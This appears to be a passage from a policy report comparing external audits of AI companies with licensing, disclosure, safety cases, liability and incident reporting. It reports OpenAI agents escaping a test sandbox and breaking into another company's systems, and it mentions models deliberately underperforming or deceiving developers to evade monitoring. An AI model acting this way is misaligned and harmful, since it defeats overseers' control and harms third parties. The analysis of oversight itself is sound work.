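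Penalties don't help much if they target the wrong behavior. In New York, an employer that posts an audit showing severe bias has complied with Local Law 144, while one that posts nothing risks a fine only if someone proves that the law applies to it. The incentives were better in the Gujarat experiment. The regulator could act against plants that broke the pollution limits, so more honest audits led plants to pollute less.

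Four cases are too few to show how much each feature contributes, and the cases differ in many other ways. Still, a duty to respond looks like the easiest feature to add for frontier developers. A company would remain free to disagree with an auditor, but everyone else could see whether it had a good reason.

*Key Institutional Considerations for Designing Effective Independent Verification Organizations* (2026) proposes a stronger version, in which the company would have to document what it had done about each finding and why, and send this to the auditor and the body that oversees auditors. The auditor would then retest the system in the settings where people use it and check whether the fix had broken something related. For example, if a developer trained a chatbot to refuse questions about poisons, the auditor would repeat those questions and also check that the chatbot would still tell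 a parent what to do if a child had swallowed bleach.

The same proposal would give the company and the oversight body the full report. A business that uses the model would get only the findings relevant to its own use, without the developer's trade secrets. The public would have less information to rely on, so the arrangement would work well only if the oversight body was willing to act.

### Can a weak audit do harm?

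Some critics think that weak audits are worse than none. *Why AI evaluation regimes are bad*, which draws on its author's experience at the advocacy group ControlAI, argues that evaluations of frontier models move the burden of proof away from AI companies. If nobody acts until an outsider has shown that a model is dangerous, every inconclusive test helps the company. The paper also argues that evaluators are less independent than they claim.

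*Who Funds Frontier AI Evaluations?* provides some support for the second point. It traces 519 evaluations cited in 75 system cards, the documents that developers publish about their models. Developers had done 68% of the evaluations internally and had helped fund some of the outside evaluators. A long list of tests in a system card can therefore look like more outside scrutiny than the model received. But the paper covers only disclosed funding, and it doesn't show that funding changed any result.

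Hiring audits provide the clearest evidence of false reassurance. Gerchick and colleagues recount that when Local Law 144 took effect, news outlets described it as making companies prove that their software "isn't sexist or racist". But employers choose whether to post their audits, and those with good results have less to fear from posting. This may help explain why 96% of the impact ratios in the 13 different reports that Wright and colleagues collected were above 0.8, the threshold in the four-fifths rule.

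The audits can also miss bias, partly because many applicants don't state their race or sex. Suppose a tool advances 500 of 1,000 men and 450 of 1,000 women. The impact ratio is 0.45 / 0.50 = 0.90, which passes comfortably. Suppose another 500 applicants didn't state their sex, and the tool advanced 100 of them. If they were all women, the true rate for women would be 550 / 1,500 = 0.37 and the ratio would be 0.73, which fails. If the 100 who advanced were men and the other 400 were women, the ratio would be 0.59. These are extreme cases, but Gerchick and colleagues found that missing data could often be enough to hide a violation.

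When a tool scores applicants, the audit can also miss unequal interview rates, because it compares the share of each group that scored above the median, whatever cut-off the employer uses. If 100 men and 100 women apply and 50 of each score above the median, the audit reports a ratio of 1. But if the employer interviews only the top ten, and nine of them are men, the interview rates are 1% for women and 9% for men, a ratio of 0.11.

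A little probability shows how much a weak audit should reassure anyone. Suppose 20% of hiring tools discriminate, and that audits always pass fair tools. The chance that a tool discriminates even though it passed is

$$P(\text{biased} \mid \text{pass}) = \frac{0.2(1-d)}{0.2(1-d) + 0.8}$$

where $d$ is the share of biased tools that the audit catches. A strong audit with $d = 0.9$ brings the chance down from 20% to about 2.4%. A weak one with $d = 0.2$ brings it down only to about 16.7%. The weak audit still provides a bit of information, but someone who mistakes it for the strong one will underestimate the risk by a factor of about seven. The danger therefore comes mostly from the mistake, and it grows if an employer or regulator relaxes other checks because of the pass.

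None of the studies here measured whether people made that mistake and acted on it. Nobody compared applicants who saw a posted audit with applicants who didn't, or checked whether employers with audits relied on their tools more heavily. There is good evidence that some companies and news outlets overstated what audits had shown, and it is reasonable to assume, though untested, that this caused harm.

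The argument about the burden of proof depends more on the law than on the audit. A regulator could delay a release when an audit is inconclusive, and missing evidence would then hurt the company. If the regulator instead treats an inconclusive audit as a pass, the company benefits from showing the auditor less. Without outside tests, the public would still have to rely on the company's own claims unless the law required proof of safety before release.

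Contract terms can make false reassurance more likely. Charnock and colleagues warn about exit clauses, which let a developer keep an embedded evaluator's findings from the public, leaving only a statement that a review took place. A reader would probably take this as a good sign, although the developer is most likely to use the clause when the review went badly. Evaluators don't need to accept such clauses to get access, since Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI all gave METR non-public information for its *Frontier Risk Report* and let it publish without their approval.

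Redactions raise a similar problem. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, has proposed that embedded evaluators be free to publish, with the company able to remove sensitive material but not findings that are merely unfavourable. Lilian Edwards, an emerita professor of law at Newcastle University, told Krywko that redactions will be "a political and commercial question, not a technical one". Marking every redaction would at least show readers where something was missing. According to Charnock and colleagues, some redactions in METR's report were unmarked.

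Auditors can prevent some false reassurance by reporting the numbers that would change a reader's mind. A hiring audit could give the share of applicants whose race or sex is unknown, the range of impact ratios possible given those unknowns, and the ratio at the cut-off the employer actually uses. In the example with 500 unknown applicants, the employer would find it much harder to advertise "0.90, but possibly as low as 0.59" as proof of fairness.

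## How does auditing compare with other ways to hold AI companies to account?

An audit can find that a company broke a rule, but somebody else has to write the rule, make the company respond and compensate anyone it hurt. Other approaches do some of these jobs, and some people would rather rely on them than on auditors. The table describes a strong version of each approach, and many real versions are weaker. One approach in the table, the safety case, is a developer's structured argument that a system is safe enough for a particular purpose.

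| Approach | Who produces the evidence | Who judges it | When it acts | What happens on failure | What affected people can do |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **External audit** | Company and auditor | Auditor | Before release and at intervals | An adverse report, which a regulator may act on | Read the report, if it is public |
| **Approval before release** | Company | Regulator | Before release | No release | Comment, if the regulator asks |
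| **Public disclosure** | Company | Anyone who reads it | At release and after changes | Bad publicity, or a fine for omissions and falsehoods | Read it, complain, go elsewhere |
| **Impact assessment** | Whoever deploys the system | Usually the same body | Before use | Redesign or cancellation | Take part, if invited |
| **Safety case** | Developer | Independent reviewer or regulator | Before a risky step | The step doesn't go ahead | Usually nothing |
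| **Government testing** | Government testers | The same testers | Mostly before release | A private warning, or a restriction where the law allows one | Usually nothing |
| **Liability and insurance** | Both sides in a lawsuit | Court, or insurer when setting a price | After harm (insurers act earlier) | Compensation, dearer cover | Sue |
| **Incident reporting and whistleblower protection** | Company or its staff | Government agency | After an incident or a warning | Investigation | Report an incident they know about |
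| **Self-regulation** | Company | Company | When the company chooses | Whatever the company promised | Complain to the company |

In most rows, the company under scrutiny supplies the evidence. Auditors, government testers and people who sue can look for their own, which is the best reason to include audits among the ways to hold companies to account. But audits shouldn't be the only way, because only a lawsuit lets affected people force a company to answer, as the last column shows.

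Nobody has directly compared the results of all these approaches. The nearest substitute is a survey of 76 experts, *Effective Mitigations for Systemic Risks from General-Purpose AI* (Uuk, Brouwer and colleagues, 2024). Depending on the type of risk, 70% to 91% agreed that reporting incidents and sharing security information would reduce it. Agreement ranged from 62% to 87% for outside audits before release, 70% to 86% for risk assessments before release, and 66% to 75% for whistleblower protection. These ranges overlap too much to rank the measures. The results also depend on the assumptions that the law requires each measure, companies carry it out well and competent regulators oversee it, which are the conditions most likely to fail in practice.

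### Approval before release

A company can't normally sell a new medicine in the US until it has shown the Food and Drug Administration (FDA) that the medicine is safe and effective, so the FDA can stop a bad one before it hurts the public. The FDA also authorises medical devices that use AI, so this approach has a track record with AI.

*Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) followed 903 of these devices up to August 2024. Of these, 43 were recalled, half of them within about 15 months of authorisation. The recall rate was 2.6% for devices with a clinical performance study and 7.8% for devices without one. Much of this gap disappeared when the researchers accounted for other differences. For a typical radiology device with no reported safety problems, they estimated the chance of recall within a year at 3.7%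 with a study and 4.9% without one, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped heavily.

The FDA had authorised 218 of the devices without such a study, so approval is only as strict as the evidence the regulator demands. The most common problem among recalled devices was how people used them, which a test before release can easily miss. The data cover only authorised devices, so they can't show how much harm the FDA prevented by rejecting others.

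The EU's AI Act leaves most providers of high-risk AI to assess themselves, but the provider of a remote face recognition system needs approval from an outside body unless it fully follows recognised technical standards.

Frontier models are harder to approve than medical devices because they have thousands of uses and no agreed equivalent of a clinical trial. CDT's *Proposals for Third-Party AI Assessment in 2026* (2026) calls it "notoriously difficult" to build evaluations that reliably measure what assessors want. Auditors face this problem too, but they can report uncertainty, whereas a licensing authority has to approve or reject the model.

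### Government testing

Government testers don't depend on fees from the companies they test, and some can use classified knowledge about weapons and hacking. In 2025, testers at the US Center for AI Standards and Innovation found two security flaws in OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent that could have let an attacker control the computer the agent was using. OpenAI reported fixing them within one business day, but the testers relied on its cooperation and couldn't have ordered the fix.

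The US has since moved towards a stronger but much less clear arrangement. An executive order of June 2026 asks companies to give the government up to 30 days to assess frontier models before release (Cameron, *Trump’s new AI executive order drastically shifts the administration’s stance*, 2026). According to Jenner & Block's *New AI Executive Order*, the arrangement is voluntary, the order prohibits mandatory licensing, and a classified benchmarking process will determine which models it covers. But later that month, OpenAI confirmed that it would first release GPT-5.6 only to organisations vetted by the federal government. Stratfor's *From Laissez-Faire to Licensing* (2026) says OpenAI restricted the release under pressure from the administration.

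Conner (2026) reports in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration’s New De Facto AI* that the government's framework was still secret in October. Ball and Frazier (2026) had argued in May, in *Kicking the Tires*, that the administration had no authority to make vetting compulsory. The Center for American Progress, a think tank, wants Congress to let the executive restrict a model temporarily, subject to mandatory disclosure, judicial review and possibly a congressional override. Those conditions matter because a secret licence can delay a product just as a public one can, without outsiders learning what standard the model met.

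### Self-regulation and disclosure

The best case for self-regulation is that developers know more about their models than anyone else and can change an internal rule overnight. The main frontier developers did write safety frameworks before any law required them. But developers can also change a rule when it becomes inconvenient. KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* reports that a Future of Life Institute safety index found four developers (Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Meta) had weakened or dropped earlier pledges to pause development near certain red lines.

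California's SB 53 turns some of these promises into legal duties. Under the text in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), a large frontier developer must publish a framework for managing catastrophic risk and follow it. The developer can still weaken its framework, but it must publish the new version and a justification within 30 days of any material change. When it releases a new model, it must also publish summaries of its risk assessments, their results and how much outside evaluators were involved.

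Supporters of transparency rules see them as a first step. AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) argues that transparency is the right place to start because AI changes faster than detailed rules can. In *Trust but Verify*, Singer, Bateman and colleagues (2026) describe SB 53 as a way to gather evidence for later policy. Companies design their own safety practices and disclose the evidence, and government bodies check it.

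Under disclosure rules, outsiders have trouble checking whether a company's risk assessments are accurate. Forlini (2026) reports in *OpenAI may have violated California’s AI safety law with latest model releases* that a watchdog, the Midas Project, accused OpenAI of failing to publish risk assessments it had promised, including for loss of control. Disclosure worked fairly well here, since an outsider could compare the promise with what OpenAI had published. But if OpenAI had published assessments that were wrong, the Midas Project would have needed access to OpenAI's tests to find out. Only the attorney general can seek penalties, of up to $1 million per violation.

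These disclosures are also of little use to someone refused a loan. *Data Governance for Generative and Agentic AI* (2026) distinguishes documentation of a system, which serves regulators and auditors, from an explanation of one decision, which serves the person affected. In *Dun & Bradstreet* (2025), a phone company had refused someone a contract costing €10 a month because of an automated credit check. The EU's top court held that the person was entitled to an intelligible explanation of how their data had been used.

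### Impact assessments and safety cases

An impact assessment is a study of how a system could affect people, done before anyone depends on it. In the best cases, the people affected help write it and can persuade the deployer to cancel the project. The risk is that it becomes mere paperwork.

South Wales Police completed an assessment before using live face recognition in public. Ed Bridges, a Cardiff resident, challenged the police in court, and in 2020 the Court of Appeal found that the assessment was deficient and that the force hadn't done enough to check the software for racial or sex bias. The manufacturer had kept details of its training data confidential. Police later commissioned tests from the National Physical Laboratory, which found no statistically significant ethnic bias at sufficiently strict settings. The assessment became useful only after a member of the public sued and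 an independent laboratory tested the software.

A safety case is more demanding because it has to reach a conclusion. A developer claiming that a model can't meaningfully help with a cyberattack might need to show that the tests cover the relevant skills, that testers drew out the model's full ability, that the model didn't deliberately underperform, and that later fine-tuning won't add the missing skills. A reviewer can challenge each step. If all four are necessary and each has an independent 95% chance of being true, the argument has a 0.95⁴ ≈ 81% chance of holding.

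In 2025, Anthropic published a similar argument that the risk of sabotage by its Claude Opus 4 model was very low. METR reviewed it and agreed with the overall conclusion, though not with all the reasoning. This shows that outsiders can review such a document, but not that the review made anyone safer.

In 2006, a British Nimrod aircraft caught fire over Afghanistan and all 14 people on board died. The official review found that the aircraft's safety case had missed the danger, partly because the people writing it assumed that the Nimrod was safe anyway. The Knight First Amendment Institute essay criticizes AI safety cases for concentrating on what a model can do and neglecting the people and institutions around it. A safety case can include both, but a developer will find it easier to write about its own model.

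### Liability and insurance

Liability gives companies a reason to prevent harm if they expect to pay for it, and it compensates victims. It doesn't require a regulator to predict what will go wrong. In 2024, a Canadian tribunal ordered Air Canada to pay a customer about C$800 after its chatbot gave wrong information about bereavement fares. The tribunal rejected the airline's argument that the chatbot was responsible for its own actions.

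The customer had a screenshot of the conversation, but a job applicant rejected by an algorithm usually has no comparable evidence. A new EU product liability directive, which covers products sold from December 9, 2026, helps some victims of defective software. Courts can order a company to disclose evidence, and if the company fails to comply, they presume that its product was defective. But the directive covers injury and damage to property, not discrimination, so it wouldn't help the applicant.

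Liability also works poorly for the largest harms, because a company can't pay more than it owns. Let $p$ be the yearly chance of a disaster, $q$ the chance that victims win in court, $H$ the harm and $W$ the company's wealth. The company's expected payment is

$$p \times q \times \min(H, W)$$

Suppose there is a 1-in-1,000 chance each year of a $2 trillion disaster, victims who sued would win half the time, and the company has $500 billion to pay them. The expected harm is $2 billion a year, but the expected payment is $250 million. A company that thinks only about money would therefore spend far too little on prevention.

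Compulsory insurance can help hold AI companies to account, because insurers have their own reasons to inspect a company before covering it. They would struggle to insure a $2 trillion loss, though, and *AI Deployment Authorisation* (2026) argues that they can't yet price AI risk because there is no standard approval showing what a system is fit to do. *California's AI Safety Law Beats New York's to Finish Line* (Winshell, 2025) reports that California legislators gave up liability provisions to get SB 53 passed.

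### A test case for incident reporting

OpenAI's agents broke into another company's systems, but a California official told legislators that the intrusion "did not meet the threshold" for reporting under SB 53, according to Mission Local. Such an intrusion seems like the kind of event an AI incident law should cover.

SB 53 requires a frontier developer to report a "critical safety incident" within 15 days of discovering it. The term covers four situations:

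1. Someone steals, alters or gains access to a frontier model's weights, and this results in death or bodily injury.
2. A catastrophic risk materialises and causes harm.
3. A developer loses control of a model, and this causes death or bodily injury.
4. A model deceives its developer to get around controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit that behaviour, in a way that shows materially increased catastrophic risk.

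The intrusion injured nobody and caused far less than $1 billion in damage, which leaves only the fourth. Arnold and Llerena (2026) go through its conditions in *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*. The agents got around OpenAI's restrictions, but they may not have deceived OpenAI to do so. The test was designed to measure hacking, not deception, so the exception for tests probably didn't apply. KQED reads the exception more broadly, but the wording supports Arnold and Llerena's reading. The hardest condition to meet is increased catastrophic risk, because much more would have to happen for this break-in to lead to mass deaths.

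That last condition gets the order wrong, because a company has to know how serious an event is before it must report it, but the state needs the report to find that out. Even then, the report would only have needed to give the date, the reason the incident qualified, a short description and whether internal use was involved. It wouldn't have had to explain how the agents escaped or how long OpenAI took to notice. It would also have been exempt from public records requests, and the state's annual summaries will be anonymised.

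Arnold and Llerena would require reports of unexpected events, signs of advanced hacking or biological ability, and failures of safeguards, even if nobody is hurt. A short notice could come first and a fuller account later. They would also give agencies power to investigate. A definition this broad will produce many trivial reports, but that seems acceptable if the first notice takes an hour to write. OpenAI, which had opposed SB 53, has asked California to strengthen it, as Constantin (2026) reports in *OpenAI asks California to strengthen SB 53 after the hack*.

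Whistleblower protection can help when a company has no duty to report. Until 2024, OpenAI's exit agreements threatened departing staff with the loss of their equity if they criticised the company. California's SB 53 bars contracts that stop certain employees from warning the authorities about serious dangers, and lets those employees sue over retaliation. These protections cover only employees responsible for assessing, managing or addressing the risk of critical safety incidents. *California AI Law Created Illusion of Whistleblower Protections* (Winshell, 2025) traces this limit to late amendments.

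"Illusion" is a bit strong, since California's general whistleblower law still protects other employees when they report lawbreaking. But the narrow definition of an incident can limit that protection too. If OpenAI had no duty under SB 53 to report the intrusion, an engineer outside the safety team who wanted to report it couldn't cite a breach of that duty as the lawbreaking.

The other approaches wouldn't have done much better. Approval and transparency reports apply when a model is released, and the main model was an internal prototype. SB 53 does require regular summaries of assessments of catastrophic risk from internal use, but the company writes those assessments itself. Hugging Face could sue for its losses, but only after the intrusion. An annual audit could have examined how OpenAI isolated its test environment. It might have found the weakness, or it might have taken place several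 months too early or too late. Wiener, the state senator who wrote SB 53, believes that SB 1047, his earlier bill that Governor Newsom vetoed in 2024, would have covered the incident. SB 1047 would also have required annual outside audits, but nobody can know whether they would have prevented the intrusion.

### How the approaches depend on each other

Suppose a company's published framework promises to test every new model for dangerous medical advice. The framework gives an auditor a promise to check, and without the auditor the public would have to take the company's word that it ran the tests. If a patient is later hurt, the patient's lawyer needs the conversation log and will want the audit report. If the company reports the injury, a regulator can tell other developers to test for the same fault, and auditors can add it to their standard.

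*Mapping General-Purpose AI Governance in Twenty AI Middle-Power Jurisdictions* (2026) similarly treats risk assessment, verification, monitoring and incident reporting as parts of an "accountability chain". The order in which governments introduce these measures matters. Record-keeping and incident reporting are good places to start because they are fairly cheap and provide evidence for everything else. Without records, liability mostly helps people who happened to save their own evidence, such as a screenshot. If governments require audits before setting a standard, each company and auditor can decide what counts as passing.

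The approaches can also undermine each other. A company that fears lawsuits may avoid writing down its doubts, which makes its records less useful to an auditor. If passing an audit gave complete protection from liability, the company would have a reason to look for the most lenient auditor. A court would do better to treat a good audit as some evidence of care and then look at what the auditor examined.

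### What the critics would do instead

**Some critics think audits protect large companies from competition.** Smaller companies don't pay proportionally less for an audit. A $5 million audit would cost 1% of annual revenue for a developer that earns $500 million a year, but 0.01% for one that earns $50 billion. These critics will see OpenAI's support for stricter rules as an attempt to keep rivals out.

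A levy based on revenue could spread the cost more fairly than the Illinois exemption for smaller developers, which leaves out small companies with dangerous models. Newsom made a similar point when he vetoed SB 1047, saying that a focus on the largest and most expensive models could give the public a "false sense of security". As for innovation, Stratfor warns that limits on releasing and exporting models could help Chinese competitors. That is a serious objection to holding back a release, but a weaker one to an audit that runs while the product is already in use.

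**Others think only licences or bans can deal with the most serious risks.** *AI Deployment Authorisation* argues that audits "produce reports, not licenses", and a company can ignore a report. No court could compensate people for an engineered pandemic. In the survey by Uuk and colleagues, 51% to 78% of experts thought that third-party red lines, with an immediate halt if a model crossed them, would effectively reduce risk.

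These critics are right that someone must have the power to stop a dangerous system. But a licensing authority needs the same evidence as an auditor, and if the tests are poor, it will license bad models or refuse good ones. Licensing only at release would also have missed the OpenAI intrusion. For the worst risks, a regulator should be able to halt training or internal use when an audit finds a serious problem or the company won't provide the evidence. A total ban doesn't need such good tests, but someone still has to check that companies obey it.

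**A third group wants affected people, not just experts, to have power.** The Knight essay points out that companies lack independence and often the expertise to understand the harm they cause. It compares a narrow focus on models to blaming the deaths after Hurricane Katrina on the broken levees alone, when weak public services and crumbling infrastructure also contributed. It argues that outside stakeholders should help decide where to intervene, including in areas unrelated to the model.

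Expert review is still necessary because affected people can't inspect a model's activations, and a risk like a pandemic affects everybody. But affected people could help choose the questions. A benefits agency could give claimants' organisations seats on the panel that sets an audit's scope. The law could also require a new audit when, say, 50 people report the same kind of harm, and let those people see the agency's answer.
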